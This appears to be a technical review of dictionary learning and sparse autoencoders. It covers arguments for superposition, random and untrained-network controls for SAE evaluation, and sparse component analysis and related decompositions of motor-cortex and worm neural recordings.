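The standard argument for superposition is still Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with its five features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case, with two features and one unit. Each feature is independently present with probability p and has strength 1 when present. If the unit represents only one feature and always treats the other as absent, the expected squared error is p. If one feature instead raises the unit's activity and the other lowers it, the sign of the activity indicates which feature is present. This code fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p² and causes a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing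 the unit is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

This calculation compares two codes and does not depend on how a network came to use either one. Sharing units therefore has the same advantage for any learner under pressure to keep as much information as possible, whether that pressure comes from a gradient or from selection. But the learner still has to find the shared code, and the toy model shows only that gradient descent can.

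Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Scherlis and colleagues of a model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average squared value, is above 3. Features with lower kurtosis get either a whole dimension or none. A feature that is usually zero but sometimes +1 or −1, with equal probability, has a kurtosis of one divided by the probability that it is nonzero, so it can share dimensions only if it is nonzero less than a third of the time. When features tend to occur together, their overlap can help reconstruction, and their directions then form clusters or rings instead of spreading apart.

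Marshall and Kirchner reanalysed the original toy-model data without reference to training in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024). They calculated how many dimensions per feature an optimal code would need and found that the trained networks came close to that number, except where they used a more robust but less efficient arrangement. If each feature is absent 90% of the time and carries a lot of information when present, the optimal code needs about a tenth of a dimension per feature.

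They also found that noise works against dense packing, because it favours using some neurons to repeat information instead of adding features. If each layer randomly loses 20% of its neurons, a code without redundancy keeps about 11% of its information after ten layers, whereas an error-correcting code can carry 80% of the original capacity through all ten. Biological neurons are noisy, so a brain may represent fewer features than its neuron count would suggest, which would weaken the case for a heavily overcomplete dictionary.

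### The cost of activity

In brains, unlike in most artificial networks, firing rates cannot be negative and every spike uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove that these limits can cause each feature to be represented by its own neurons. They consider independent task factors, each ranging from −a to a, and neurons whose activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant baseline high enough to keep the activity from falling below zero. Among such codes with the same total variance, those that use the least energy, measured as the average squared activity, give each neuron at most one factor.

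Comparing two neurons shows why. One responds to a single factor with weight 1, and the other mixes two factors with weights 0.8 and −0.6. Both have the same variance, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If each factor can fall as low as −a and rise as high as a, the single-factor neuron needs a baseline of a to keep its activity from going negative. The mixed neuron needs 1.4a, because both factors can pull it down at once. If the factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average squared activity is about 1.33 for the first neuron and 2.29 for the second.

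In a second theorem, the neurons receive only a mixture of the factors and must represent that mixture well enough to reconstruct it. The same separation follows if the mixture keeps the factors perpendicular and the readout weights have a fixed overall size. A later correction added the assumption that the activity is a linear function of the factors, because the result fails without it. The theory therefore explains why features that already add would line up with individual neurons, but not why features add.

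In simulations by Whittington and colleagues, simple linear networks separated the factors only when all the constraints applied together. Penalising activity to make it sparse did not have the same effect. Deeper networks that received a distorted version of the factors mixed them in early layers and separated them in later ones.

The theory also predicts when brains should mix features. Rats and mice have grid cells, which track the animal's location, and object-vector cells, which track its position relative to objects. If objects appear in different places in different settings, the two kinds of position vary independently, and the theory predicts separate groups of cells. If objects always appear in the same places, the animal's location determines its position relative to them, and the theory predicts no such separation.

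If a brain area meets these conditions and has at least as many neurons as factors, a dictionary will find little that single neurons do not already show. The energy argument applies to any learner that is penalized for activity, whatever rule it uses to reduce the penalty. The argument for superposition starts instead from a shortage of neurons, so a dictionary's usefulness for a brain depends partly on whether neurons or energy are scarcer.

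### Perfect behaviour without the expected features

A learner can perform well without having additive features. A task with ten on-off features has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. One learner gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the features present, so its activity is built from ten atoms. Another has one neuron for each combination and activates only that neuron when the combination occurs, like a lookup table. This second learner makes no mistakes if it stores the right answer for every combination.

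A dictionary of 1,024 atoms fitted to the second learner reconstructs its activity perfectly with one atom active at a time. Each atom represents a complete combination, such as "features 1, 4 and 9 present, all others absent", and none represents a single feature. A smaller dictionary would not reveal the ten features either. The 1,024 activity patterns are all perpendicular to one another, so ten atoms could explain only about 1% of the activity if the combinations were equally common.

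A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activity can predict a property, but its success does not show that a feature has a direction of its own. Here, feature 4 is present in 512 combinations, so adding up the activity of the corresponding 512 neurons is enough to tell perfectly whether it is present, and the same method works for the other nine features. But switching feature 4 on moves the activity from one neuron to another, and which two neurons are involved depends on the other nine features. The same change therefore moves the activity in 512 different directions.

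A shortage of neurons makes a lookup table harder to use. A learner with only 20 neurons could still assign each combination a random pattern of activity, but the next layer would have difficulty reading it. By a classical result, a unit that takes a weighted sum of N inputs can sort only about 2N random patterns into two arbitrary groups. With 20 neurons that is about 40 patterns, far fewer than the 1,024 combinations. A lookup table also has no answer for a combination it has not stored, whereas an additive code can represent one immediately. A large network that only receives familiar inputs faces neither problem. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which kind of code a network uses. For example, image networks produced by evolution and by gradient descent can draw the same picture with very different internal structure.

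### Which learners have reason to meet the requirements

Above all, features must add, meaning that the activity for two features together is the sum of the activity for each alone. Elhage and colleagues argue that ordinary network layers encourage this because each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. Units in most evolved, energy-based and spiking networks also take weighted sums, as biological neurons roughly do. The argument therefore applies under any learning rule, provided other units take the activity as input. An untrained network has no such pressure, although its activity can inherit structure from its inputs. Energy-based networks are a less certain case because their neurons influence one another while they settle, so the settled states for individual features need not add.

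Even a strong reason to produce linear features does not make every feature linear. Lee and colleagues describe language models that had learned both the capitals of countries and the chief executives of companies. A linear map takes a country to its capital, but no such map takes a company to its chief executive. Relations tended to be linear when their two sides often appeared together in the training text. Nobody yet knows whether this frequency causes the linearity.

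Only a few features can be active at once, and whether this holds depends more on the world and the task than on the learning rule. A learner with too few neurons may drop features that are usually present and keep rarer ones in superposition, which helps keep the number of active features low. But the dictionary may merge features that often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces atoms that mix features to how often those features occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. Two independent features each present half the time occur together in a quarter of all inputs. The small networks that researchers often build to study other learning rules may have only a handful of features, with many present at once. A dictionary could fail on such a network whether or not backpropagation had trained it.

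The directions must also stay the same across contexts. Lee and colleagues give an example from a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The colour of "my piece" changes with every turn, so in a network that represents ownership, the direction for "black" reverses each turn while the ownership directions stay the same.

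An artificial network with frozen connections can respond the same way to the same input throughout a recording, provided it starts from the same state each time. But a brain usually keeps learning during a recording. If its connections change enough, a feature may move to a new direction partway through, and a fixed dictionary would then need two atoms to represent it.

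## Controls: untrained networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network has no learned features for a dictionary to find. If a dictionary fitted to its activity scores as well as one fitted to a trained network, the score does not measure learning. Researchers have made this comparison on language models, and have also kept the trained network but made part of the dictionary random. In both cases some standard measures of quality barely changed, so those measures alone are weak evidence that a dictionary has found learned features in a brain or a spiking network.

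### Untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted TopK SAEs to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The dictionaries had 64 atoms per dimension, with 32 active at a time, and the data came from 100 million tokens of web text. Each model appeared in five versions:

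- the trained model
- the model at its original random starting point, before any training
- a copy in which Gaussian noise replaced every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of every embedding, so that the same word never entered the same way twice

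The last version was a negative control, which should score no better than chance.

For each of 100 randomly chosen atoms per SAE, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) read the text that most activated the atom and wrote a description of the atom. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the atom was active. The score was the chance of ranking a correct marking above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. At 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise-fed network stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also much closer between the trained and randomised networks than between either and the noise-fed one. Heap and colleagues rechecked two models with ten times more data and found the same pattern.

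In the smallest models, the randomised versions did have relatively low description scores compared with the trained ones. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose scores had separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Random copies with matched weight sizes resembled the trained model more closely than the network before training did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. Researchers who compare a trained model only with its untrained starting point could therefore mistake a change in weight size for learned structure.

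The entropy of an atom's activity across tokens did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated it from each atom's total activity on each distinct token in its strongest examples. An atom that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. The noise-fed network also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained models had atoms that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

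An example from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model shows why the description scores were so high. One atom responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, simulators or running shoes. This response is easy to describe and predict, but it requires no training.

### How sparse input survives random weights

Suppose the input to a network is a sparse sum of atoms plus some noise, x = Dz + e. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

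Wx = (WD)z + We

The output has the same form as the input, with the same sparse code z and a new dictionary WD. A dictionary fitted to the output can therefore recover the input's code, provided that W keeps the atoms distinct, as random matrices usually do. If W has m rows of suitably scaled Gaussian noise, it preserves the inner product of two unit-length atoms a and b on average, with a standard deviation of √((1 + (a·b)²)/m). For perpendicular atoms and 768 outputs, the standard deviation is about 0.036. The same algebra explains why Hillar and Sommer could recover correct codes from randomly compressed images.

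Text is an extreme case because each position contains one token out of tens of thousands, so the input is already a sparse code with a single active entry. A random network gives the same token a similar vector wherever it appears. The noise-fed control removed this regularity.

Real layers also set negative values to zero, which can itself add sparsity. Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. SAEs described these data much more sparsely than Gaussian data with the same mean and variance. The difference was much smaller after both datasets had passed through a random two-layer network, apparently because the network made even the structureless Gaussian data look fairly sparse. Heap and colleagues did not determine whether their language-model results are explained by sparsity preserved from the input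 or sparsity added by the network.

The problem should be smaller when useful features are not already sparse in the input. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others, is a relation between pieces, so the network cannot copy it from its input as a token. Natural images are a harder case for this control, because Olshausen and Field used dictionary learning to find sparse structure in the images themselves.

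### Measures that favour the trained network

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, compared dictionaries of about 16,000 atoms fitted to the tenth layer of Pythia-1B with ones fitted to the same layer of the model's random starting point. The trained model's SAEs did only slightly better on automated descriptions, but far better on most tests that used human labels. In one of these, a classifier had to identify a property such as a person's profession from very few atoms. On such tests, the random model's SAEs did about as well as reading the network's activity directly, or worse.

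Part of this advantage comes from the networks rather than the dictionaries. A classifier with access to the whole activity vector reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the random network had kept most of the information needed for the task without training. A classifier's success on a brain recording is equally weak evidence that the brain learned the property, because the information may already have been in the stimulus.

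The random model scored higher than the trained model on one test, targeted probe perturbation. This test trains a classifier for each of several categories, deletes the atoms most relevant to one category, and checks whether that category's classifier loses more accuracy than the others. Karvonen and colleagues distrust the result because the test compares changes within one model, and the random model's classifiers started from a much lower accuracy. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why the random model scored higher, since a classifier that starts lower has less accuracy to lose. They raise the same concern about a test of removing spurious correlations, so the trained model's win on that test calls for the same caution.

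### Random dictionaries on trained networks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data with known features. The data had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 features, with 20 active on average, and each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. With realistic differences in how often features occurred, all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. These data are unusually hard. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n scales with k log(n/k), which is about 101 here before multiplying by any constant, and the data have only 100. But when all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them,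 so in that case the data contained enough information and the other three SAEs failed to use it.

They then fitted SAEs to two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three partly random versions. The first had fixed random atoms and a trained encoder. The second had a fixed random encoder, with trained atoms and thresholds. In the third, all parts were trained, but each atom had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for the twelfth layer of Gemma, with 73,728 atoms and about 160 active at a time. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best atom. Causal editing tests whether changing atoms can alter one fact about a subject, such as Paris, without altering others.

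| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms, trained encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, trained atoms | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose atoms stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current tests cannot confirm that features are meaningful.

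No single baseline comes close to full training on every measure, so "match" is too strong. The baseline with random atoms comes close on probing, and the one whose atoms stay near their random start comes close on editing. Across models, layers and baselines, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three runs, too few to show that the methods are equal in the remaining cases.

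The most successful baseline is also much less random than it sounds. If an atom starts in a random direction r, and a true feature f is perpendicular to r, training can move the atom to 0.8r + 0.6f without breaking the constraint. The atom then has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature. This shows that the atoms cannot match arbitrary features closely, but they could still align with them partially. Better evidence for their view is that tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, although an atom can then reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature.

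The other two baselines also learn something. With random atoms, the encoder can still learn when to activate each one, and the version in the table uses atoms drawn to match the overall correlations in the activity. Probing selects the best of tens of thousands of atoms, and some of them will fit any given label by chance. A high score for the selected atom is therefore poor evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

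Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted SAEs to vectors that summarise satellite images. In one data set, 88% of atoms matched at most one of 20 groups of geographic concepts, and most matched none, whereas a typical raw dimension matched 12. Random atoms with a trained encoder were similarly selective, so sparsity alone explains this. Training the atoms did improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as random atoms did.

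*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found a clearer advantage for the learned dictionary when using SAE codes to match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics. The learned dictionary outperformed a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, which met a criterion set in advance. This baseline used a random encoder, so it was easier to beat than one with random atoms and a trained encoder.

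Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which only 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer are active at once, so that the correct atoms are known. An SAE of the right size and sparsity reached an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with these atoms. Evenly spread random directions would reach about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but was far from recovering the neurons. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. This suggests recording a circuit's inputs as well as its outputs, which is often possible in an artificial network but rarely in a brain.

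### Refitting gives different atoms

SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn substantially different dictionaries from the same data. Paulo and Belrose reported this in 2025, as did Nelson and colleagues after repeated fits to Pythia-160M. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest one explanation, which is that atoms stay close to where they start, so runs with different starts end with different atoms. After 5% of training in one of their runs, most atoms had barely moved, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, close to its final 86%.

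The data may still determine a single answer. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) ran sparse coding on artificial data, starting from either an SAE's dictionary or a random one. Reaching a correlation of 0.94 with the true codes took about 5 rounds from the SAE's dictionary and about 50 from the random one, but both runs converged to the same optimum. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the SAE's encoder with sparse coding throughout training. This method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed badly. On real vision and language models, its atoms agreed across runs 17.6% better than the average for six kinds of SAE, and its codes agreed 35.9% better.

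Choi and colleagues also found that agreement between runs correlated with accuracy on artificial data, at 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes. But those data were sparse sums of fixed directions. If a learner's activity lies on a curved surface instead, the runs can agree with each other and still be wrong.

### Four controls for an unusual learner

Anyone who fits a dictionary to an unfamiliar learning system needs at least four comparisons, three of which can be made in a brain in almost the same form.

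| Control | What a clear difference or agreement rules out | Counterpart for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy with the same inputs | The input or the architecture alone explains the atoms | A random network that receives the same stimuli, or the same brain area before learning |
| Random dictionary of equal size and sparsity | Sparsity and a large choice of atoms explain the scores | The same |
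| Shuffled data | Simple statistics of the neurons explain the atoms | The same |
| Repeated fits | The atoms depend on the random start | The same, plus fits to separate parts of the recording |

Shuffling the order of whole activity vectors is not a useful control, because an ordinary SAE ignores their order. Shuffling each neuron's activity separately keeps its distribution of firing rates but breaks every relationship between neurons. Gaussian data with the same means and correlations keep the pairwise relationships but lose each neuron's distribution of firing rates. Such data favour no particular dictionary, because after rescaling to equal variance they have the same distribution in every direction. A recording could do better than both controls just because its neurons are correlated and usually quiet. A stricter control would generate correlated Gaussian data and then replace each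 neuron's values, in rank order, with its recorded firing rates.

Testing whether atoms match a stimulus or behaviour requires a different shuffle. Shifting the activity in time relative to the stimulus breaks any true match but keeps the slow changes in both, which can produce false matches on their own. A large dictionary also creates thousands of chances for a false match. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gave each of 512 active atoms from Pythia-70M a synthetic twin with similar correlations but no extra information about whether a film review was positive. Only 129 atoms predicted the label clearly better than their twins, at a target false-discovery rate of 10%. The guarantee on that rate assumes Gaussian activity, which sparse codes do not have. An atom that fails the test may also represent something other than sentiment. The method needs only codes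 and labels, so it could also work on brain recordings, although an atom could pass without reflecting anything the brain had learned.

An untrained copy is easy to obtain for most artificial learners. Researchers can use the first generation of an evolved network or the initial connections of an energy-based network, or they can scramble the final weights while preserving their overall magnitude. For a spiking network, they should also match firing rates, because a random network that is nearly silent or constantly active would be too easy to beat.

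A brain has no untrained copy to use as a control. A random artificial network that receives the same images or sounds can show how much structure the stimulus alone could produce, especially if it has as many units as the recording has neurons, with similar firing rates and noise. But its architecture is only a guess at the brain's, so finding more structure in the brain does not show whether learning or architecture produced it. Recording the same neurons before and after an animal learns a task keeps the architecture fixed and isolates what that task added. However, evolution, development and earlier experience had shaped the brain before the first recording, and changes in attention or movement between the recordings can look like new features. A control group that gets the same stimuli and rewards, but no task to learn, would help separate changes in attention or movement from learning.

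## Decomposing neural recordings into components that are active at different times

Neuroscientists usually decompose a recording into far fewer components than there are recorded neurons. A component is an atom together with its time course, which is the atom's entry in the code at every moment. These components count as sparse because each one's time course is zero or nearly zero for much of the recording. The aim is to separate things that a brain does at different times with the same neurons, such as planning a movement and carrying it out.

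### Cell assemblies

A cell assembly is a group of neurons that tend to fire together. Independent component analysis (ICA) can find assemblies in spike trains, the lists of times at which each neuron fired. Researchers usually start by counting each neuron's spikes in short time bins, often about 25 milliseconds long, and rescaling the counts so that every neuron has a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then estimate the number of assemblies from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure the variance along each of its main directions. If N neurons fired independently over T bins, nearly all the eigenvalues would lie below (1 + √(N/T))², which is about 1.09 for 100 neurons recorded for 20 minutes in 25-millisecond bins. The number of eigenvalues above this limit is the estimated number of assemblies.

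The eigenvectors for these eigenvalues often mix assemblies, because principal components analysis (PCA) chooses them only for the variance they capture. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches the same space for directions along which the activity is as far from a bell curve as possible. A sum of independent signals is closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves, so the least bell-shaped directions are good guesses at the original signals. The activity of an assembly that is usually silent and occasionally very active is far from a bell curve, so ICA often returns sparse components even though its objective does not include sparsity.

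Each direction gives every neuron a weight, and the neurons with large weights form the assembly. A neuron can belong to several assemblies, but this procedure cannot find more assemblies than neurons. It can also miss an assembly whose members fire one after another over a period much longer than a time bin.

### The objective of Sparse Component Analysis

Sparse Component Analysis (SCA) penalises activity directly. Zimnik, An and colleagues describe it in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, the manuscript of a study that appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2026. Let X be a recording with one row per moment and one column per neuron. SCA computes the time courses as Z = XU and rebuilds the recording as ZV, leaving out two constants. The rows of V are the atoms, each of length one. The fit minimises

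‖W(X − ZV)‖² + λ₁‖Z‖₁ + λ₂‖VVᵀ − I‖²

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, except that the matrix W weights each moment, by default giving less weight to moments when the population is more active. Motor cortex fires much more during a movement than while the animal prepares for it, so without these weights the fit would be good for the movement but poor for the preparation. The last term is new and penalizes overlap between atoms. VVᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of atoms, and any difference between it and the identity matrix I adds to the penalty.

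SCA resembles an SAE without the zeroing step. Each time course is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, so it can be negative and is rarely exactly zero. A larger difference is that SCA penalizes overlap between components' directions. A space with N dimensions has room for only N perpendicular directions, so SCA cannot find more separate components than there are neurons, and therefore cannot reveal superposition. In practice, Zimnik and colleagues fitted far fewer components than neurons. They do not expect SCA to be informative where the neurons already form a sparse code.

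Although the components are "sparse in time", SCA ignores the order of the moments, as an ordinary SAE does.

### Why components that take turns are easier to find

If two components are never active together, the code is (1, 0) while one is active and (0, 1) while the other is, so its absolute values add up to 1. Rotating the two atoms by 45 degrees within their plane, and adjusting the code to match, leaves the reconstruction unchanged but turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), which raises the sum to √2, or about 1.41. Any other rotation that mixes the components also raises the sum, because the two short sides of a right triangle add up to more than the long side. The penalty is therefore lowest for the true components.

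When both components are active, mixing them has the opposite effect. The code (1, 1) has a sum of 2, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns it into (√2, 0), with a sum of only √2. Suppose each component is active for a time T and they overlap for a time τ. The totals are

without rotation: 2T
with rotation: 2√2(T − τ) + √2τ

The true components are sparser as long as their overlap τ is below (2 − √2)T, which is about 58.6% of T. If each component lasts 100 milliseconds and they overlap for 50, the totals are 200 for the true components and 212 for the alternative, so SCA recovers the true components. If they overlap for 80, the totals are 200 and 170, so SCA returns one component for what the two have in common and another for the difference between them.

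The exact limit applies to two pulses of equal and constant strength. If the strengths at some moment are a and b, rotating by 45 degrees changes the penalty from |a| + |b| to √2 times the larger of |a| and |b|. Mixing lowers the penalty only at moments when the weaker component is more than about 41% as strong as the stronger one. Two components that always occur together could still be separated if their relative strengths vary enough.

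Musacchio (2026) isolated this effect in *Sparse component analysis*, using a small simulation of two partly overlapping processes. PCA found the right plane but the wrong axes within it, and its components had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the true ones. Rotating the axes to minimise the sum of absolute values raised the average correlation to about 0.85.

Zimnik and colleagues consider the limit on overlap acceptable and possibly desirable, since it is unclear whether two processes that nearly always occur together should count as separate. This is sensible, but it makes the components depend on the experiment as well as the brain. If a task never lets an animal prepare without moving, SCA may fail to separate preparation from movement even if the brain keeps them separate.

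### Reaching and cycling monkeys

Zimnik and colleagues first applied SCA to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that saw a target, waited, reached for it, held their hand there and then returned to the start. Earlier studies had used the timing of such tasks to show that preparation and movement occupy different directions in neural activity. Zimnik and colleagues gave SCA no timing information and fitted eight components to the averaged activity of 124 neurons. Three components were active mainly before a movement, three during it and two while the monkey held its position. In every component, one of these stages accounted for more than 60% of the variation between reach directions. PCA with the same weighting explained almost the same amount of variance, but its components mixed the stages.

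The researchers also used the known timing of the stages to fit a separate set of directions to each one, then tried to predict each SCA component from a single set. The average R², the share of variance predicted, was 0.93 for SCA components, 0.79 for PCA components and 0.72 for randomly rotated ones, so PCA did little better than chance. When the researchers fitted SCA only to the waiting period, during which preparation is fairly steady, it did not divide the activity into early and late parts any more than PCA did.

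The penalty on overlap mattered when there were many components. With 50, ICA tended to put outward and return reaches in separate components. Only 26% of its movement components varied substantially in both kinds of reach, compared with 78% for SCA. Nobody knows the correct percentage, but separating the reaches completely would be misleading. A separate measure of shared dimensions, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.43 for the two kinds of reach and only 0.1 for preparation and movement.

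It would also be misleading to say that the outward and return reaches share all their components. How much reuse SCA finds depends partly on how many components the researcher requests. In Northwestern Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity*, the senior researcher Joshua Glaser says that the brain uses the same mechanism for both reaches. The fit with eight components supports this better than the fit with 24, in which the reaches shared some movement components but not others. In a second monkey, whose return reaches were about half as fast as its outward ones, the 24 components were mostly used for one reach or the other, and the measure of shared dimensions was 0.29.

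In another task, monkeys turned a hand pedal to travel along a virtual track. SCA again found components for preparation, movement and posture, along with others that became active about half a second before the monkey stopped. Movements of four and seven cycles used the same components, but the middle stage lasted longer for seven. The stopping components are the more interesting result because nobody had specified such a stage in advance. They might reflect preparation to stop or the process of stopping itself, and Zimnik and colleagues say further experiments are needed to decide.

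A version of the task with two pedals tests whether components add when both arms move. Most neurons responded to movements of either arm, but SCA found almost entirely separate components for the left and right arms. Both sets became active when both arms moved. However, the total variance was lower than the sum of the variances for each arm moving alone, and a few components appeared only in two-armed movements. A dictionary can represent the lower variance with smaller coefficients. The extra components are a larger departure from addition, because the activity for either arm alone would not predict them.

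### Worms and an artificial network

Researchers can identify individual neurons across animals in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Zimnik and colleagues fitted 15 components to the activity of 49 to 54 neurons in each of eight male worms, recorded during a single mating bout. Many components followed one behaviour, such as turning or the start of copulation. The average correlation between a component and its best-matching behaviour was 0.47, compared with 0.37 for PCA.

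The atoms also matched earlier findings about particular neurons. Atoms for turning gave a large weight to PVV, which drives turning during mating. The researchers then applied atoms from one worm to the activity of another and compared the resulting time courses with the second worm's behaviour. For the atoms most closely tied to behaviour, the average correlation was 0.48, against 0.39 with PCA. This is better evidence than agreement between repeated fits to one animal, because each worm supplies new data. But many of these neurons are specialised, so SCA had less mixing to undo than in monkey recordings.

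The artificial network had 128 recurrent units and was trained by backpropagation on fifteen tasks. Earlier analysis showed that such networks reuse a small number of computations across tasks. Single units in this network were active in many tasks, whereas SCA found components for the relevant stimulus, the network's decision and the moment to respond. In a task that required a response opposite to the stimulus, the order within the decision component was the reverse of that in the ordinary task, even before the network produced any output. The example suggests that SCA can work on learners trained in very different ways, although the earlier analysis did not provide a list of true components for checking SCA's results.

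Most of these comparisons test whether SCA chooses better axes than other methods, not whether learning produced the components. A random network that received a target signal and then a go signal would probably also have components active at different times. The separation of preparation from movement is more convincing than this control alone would suggest because other experiments support it, but a newly discovered component has no such support. For the cycling and worm recordings, the researchers set the sparsity penalty to about ten times its default, choosing values that did not noticeably harm the reconstruction.

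### Subskills in motor cortex

Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, used SCA to ask whether motor cortex has one general way of producing force or many specialised ones. Two monkeys pushed on a fixed handle to move a Pac-Man icon up and down and intercept a path of dots. The paths required steady forces, ramps and oscillations of various speeds. Because the monkeys always pushed in the same direction, activity in motor cortex should have been simple if it mainly reflected motor output.

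More than 75 principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance across 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other, pooled over many sessions. Four were enough for the motor units, which are groups of muscle fibres that each follow a single neuron in the spinal cord. SCA resolved about 26 components in one monkey and 24 in the other. In the first monkey, each force pattern used an average of 7.3 components, and each component took part in an average of 3 of the 12 patterns.

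Some components appeared in new combinations. During a slow oscillation, one group was active as the force rose and another as it fell. The same groups were active during slow upward and downward ramps, respectively. During an oscillation that gradually sped up, the components for medium frequencies were active first, followed by those for high frequencies. No component accounted for more than 6.3% of the captured variance, yet together they predicted force with an R² of 0.98. Discarding small components would therefore have removed much of the relevant activity.

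The motor units are a useful control because they were active during the same movements. SCA did not find sparse components in them, even when Amematsro and colleagues increased the penalty enough to worsen the reconstruction. The task and the method together are therefore not enough to produce sparse components.

Another experiment reversed the display, so that pushing harder moved Pac-Man down. The monkeys produced nearly the same forces, but their neural activity occupied different locations and partly different directions. This supports the idea that motor cortex represents more than motor output. It does not show that every component is a reusable subskill, because some components took part in only one force pattern. A dozen patterns are too few to tell whether such a component is a specialised part that other tasks would reuse or only describes that one pattern.

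### Kernels, event times and amplitudes

SCA describes activity at each moment separately, so it has no way to represent a response that unfolds over half a second as a single event. DUNL, short for deconvolutional unrolled neural learning, does this with kernels. A kernel is the typical time course of a neuron's response to one kind of event. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, model a neuron's firing as a baseline plus copies of its kernels, each placed at the time of an event and multiplied by an amplitude:

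rate(t) = g(b + Σₖ Σₛ hₖ(s) zₖ(t − s))

Here hₖ is a kernel, zₖ is zero except when an event occurs, b is the baseline and g converts the total into a firing rate. Suppose the kernel is (4, 2, 1), one event has amplitude 1, and another with amplitude 0.5 follows one time step later. Ignoring g and b, the response is (4, 4, 2, 0.5). A spike count over this period would combine the two events, whereas DUNL can recover the time and size of each.

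Each atom is a kernel placed at one possible time. With two kernels, the dictionary for a single neuron's recording is overcomplete because it has almost twice as many atoms as the recording has time steps. Unlike SCA, DUNL can find two signals in one neuron.

The encoder comes from an optimisation algorithm for sparse coding, which adjusts the amplitudes over many rounds and sets any negative ones to zero. Researchers "unroll" the algorithm by fixing the number of rounds and treating each as a layer of a neural network, then train the kernels through all the layers. The result is a convolutional sparse autoencoder whose weights are the kernels, so they have a direct meaning. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* used an encoder with 100 rounds, which is much closer to sparse coding than the one-pass encoder of an ordinary SAE. The study gave DUNL the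 times of the odour pulses, so DUNL estimated the shape and size of each response but did not have to discover the events.

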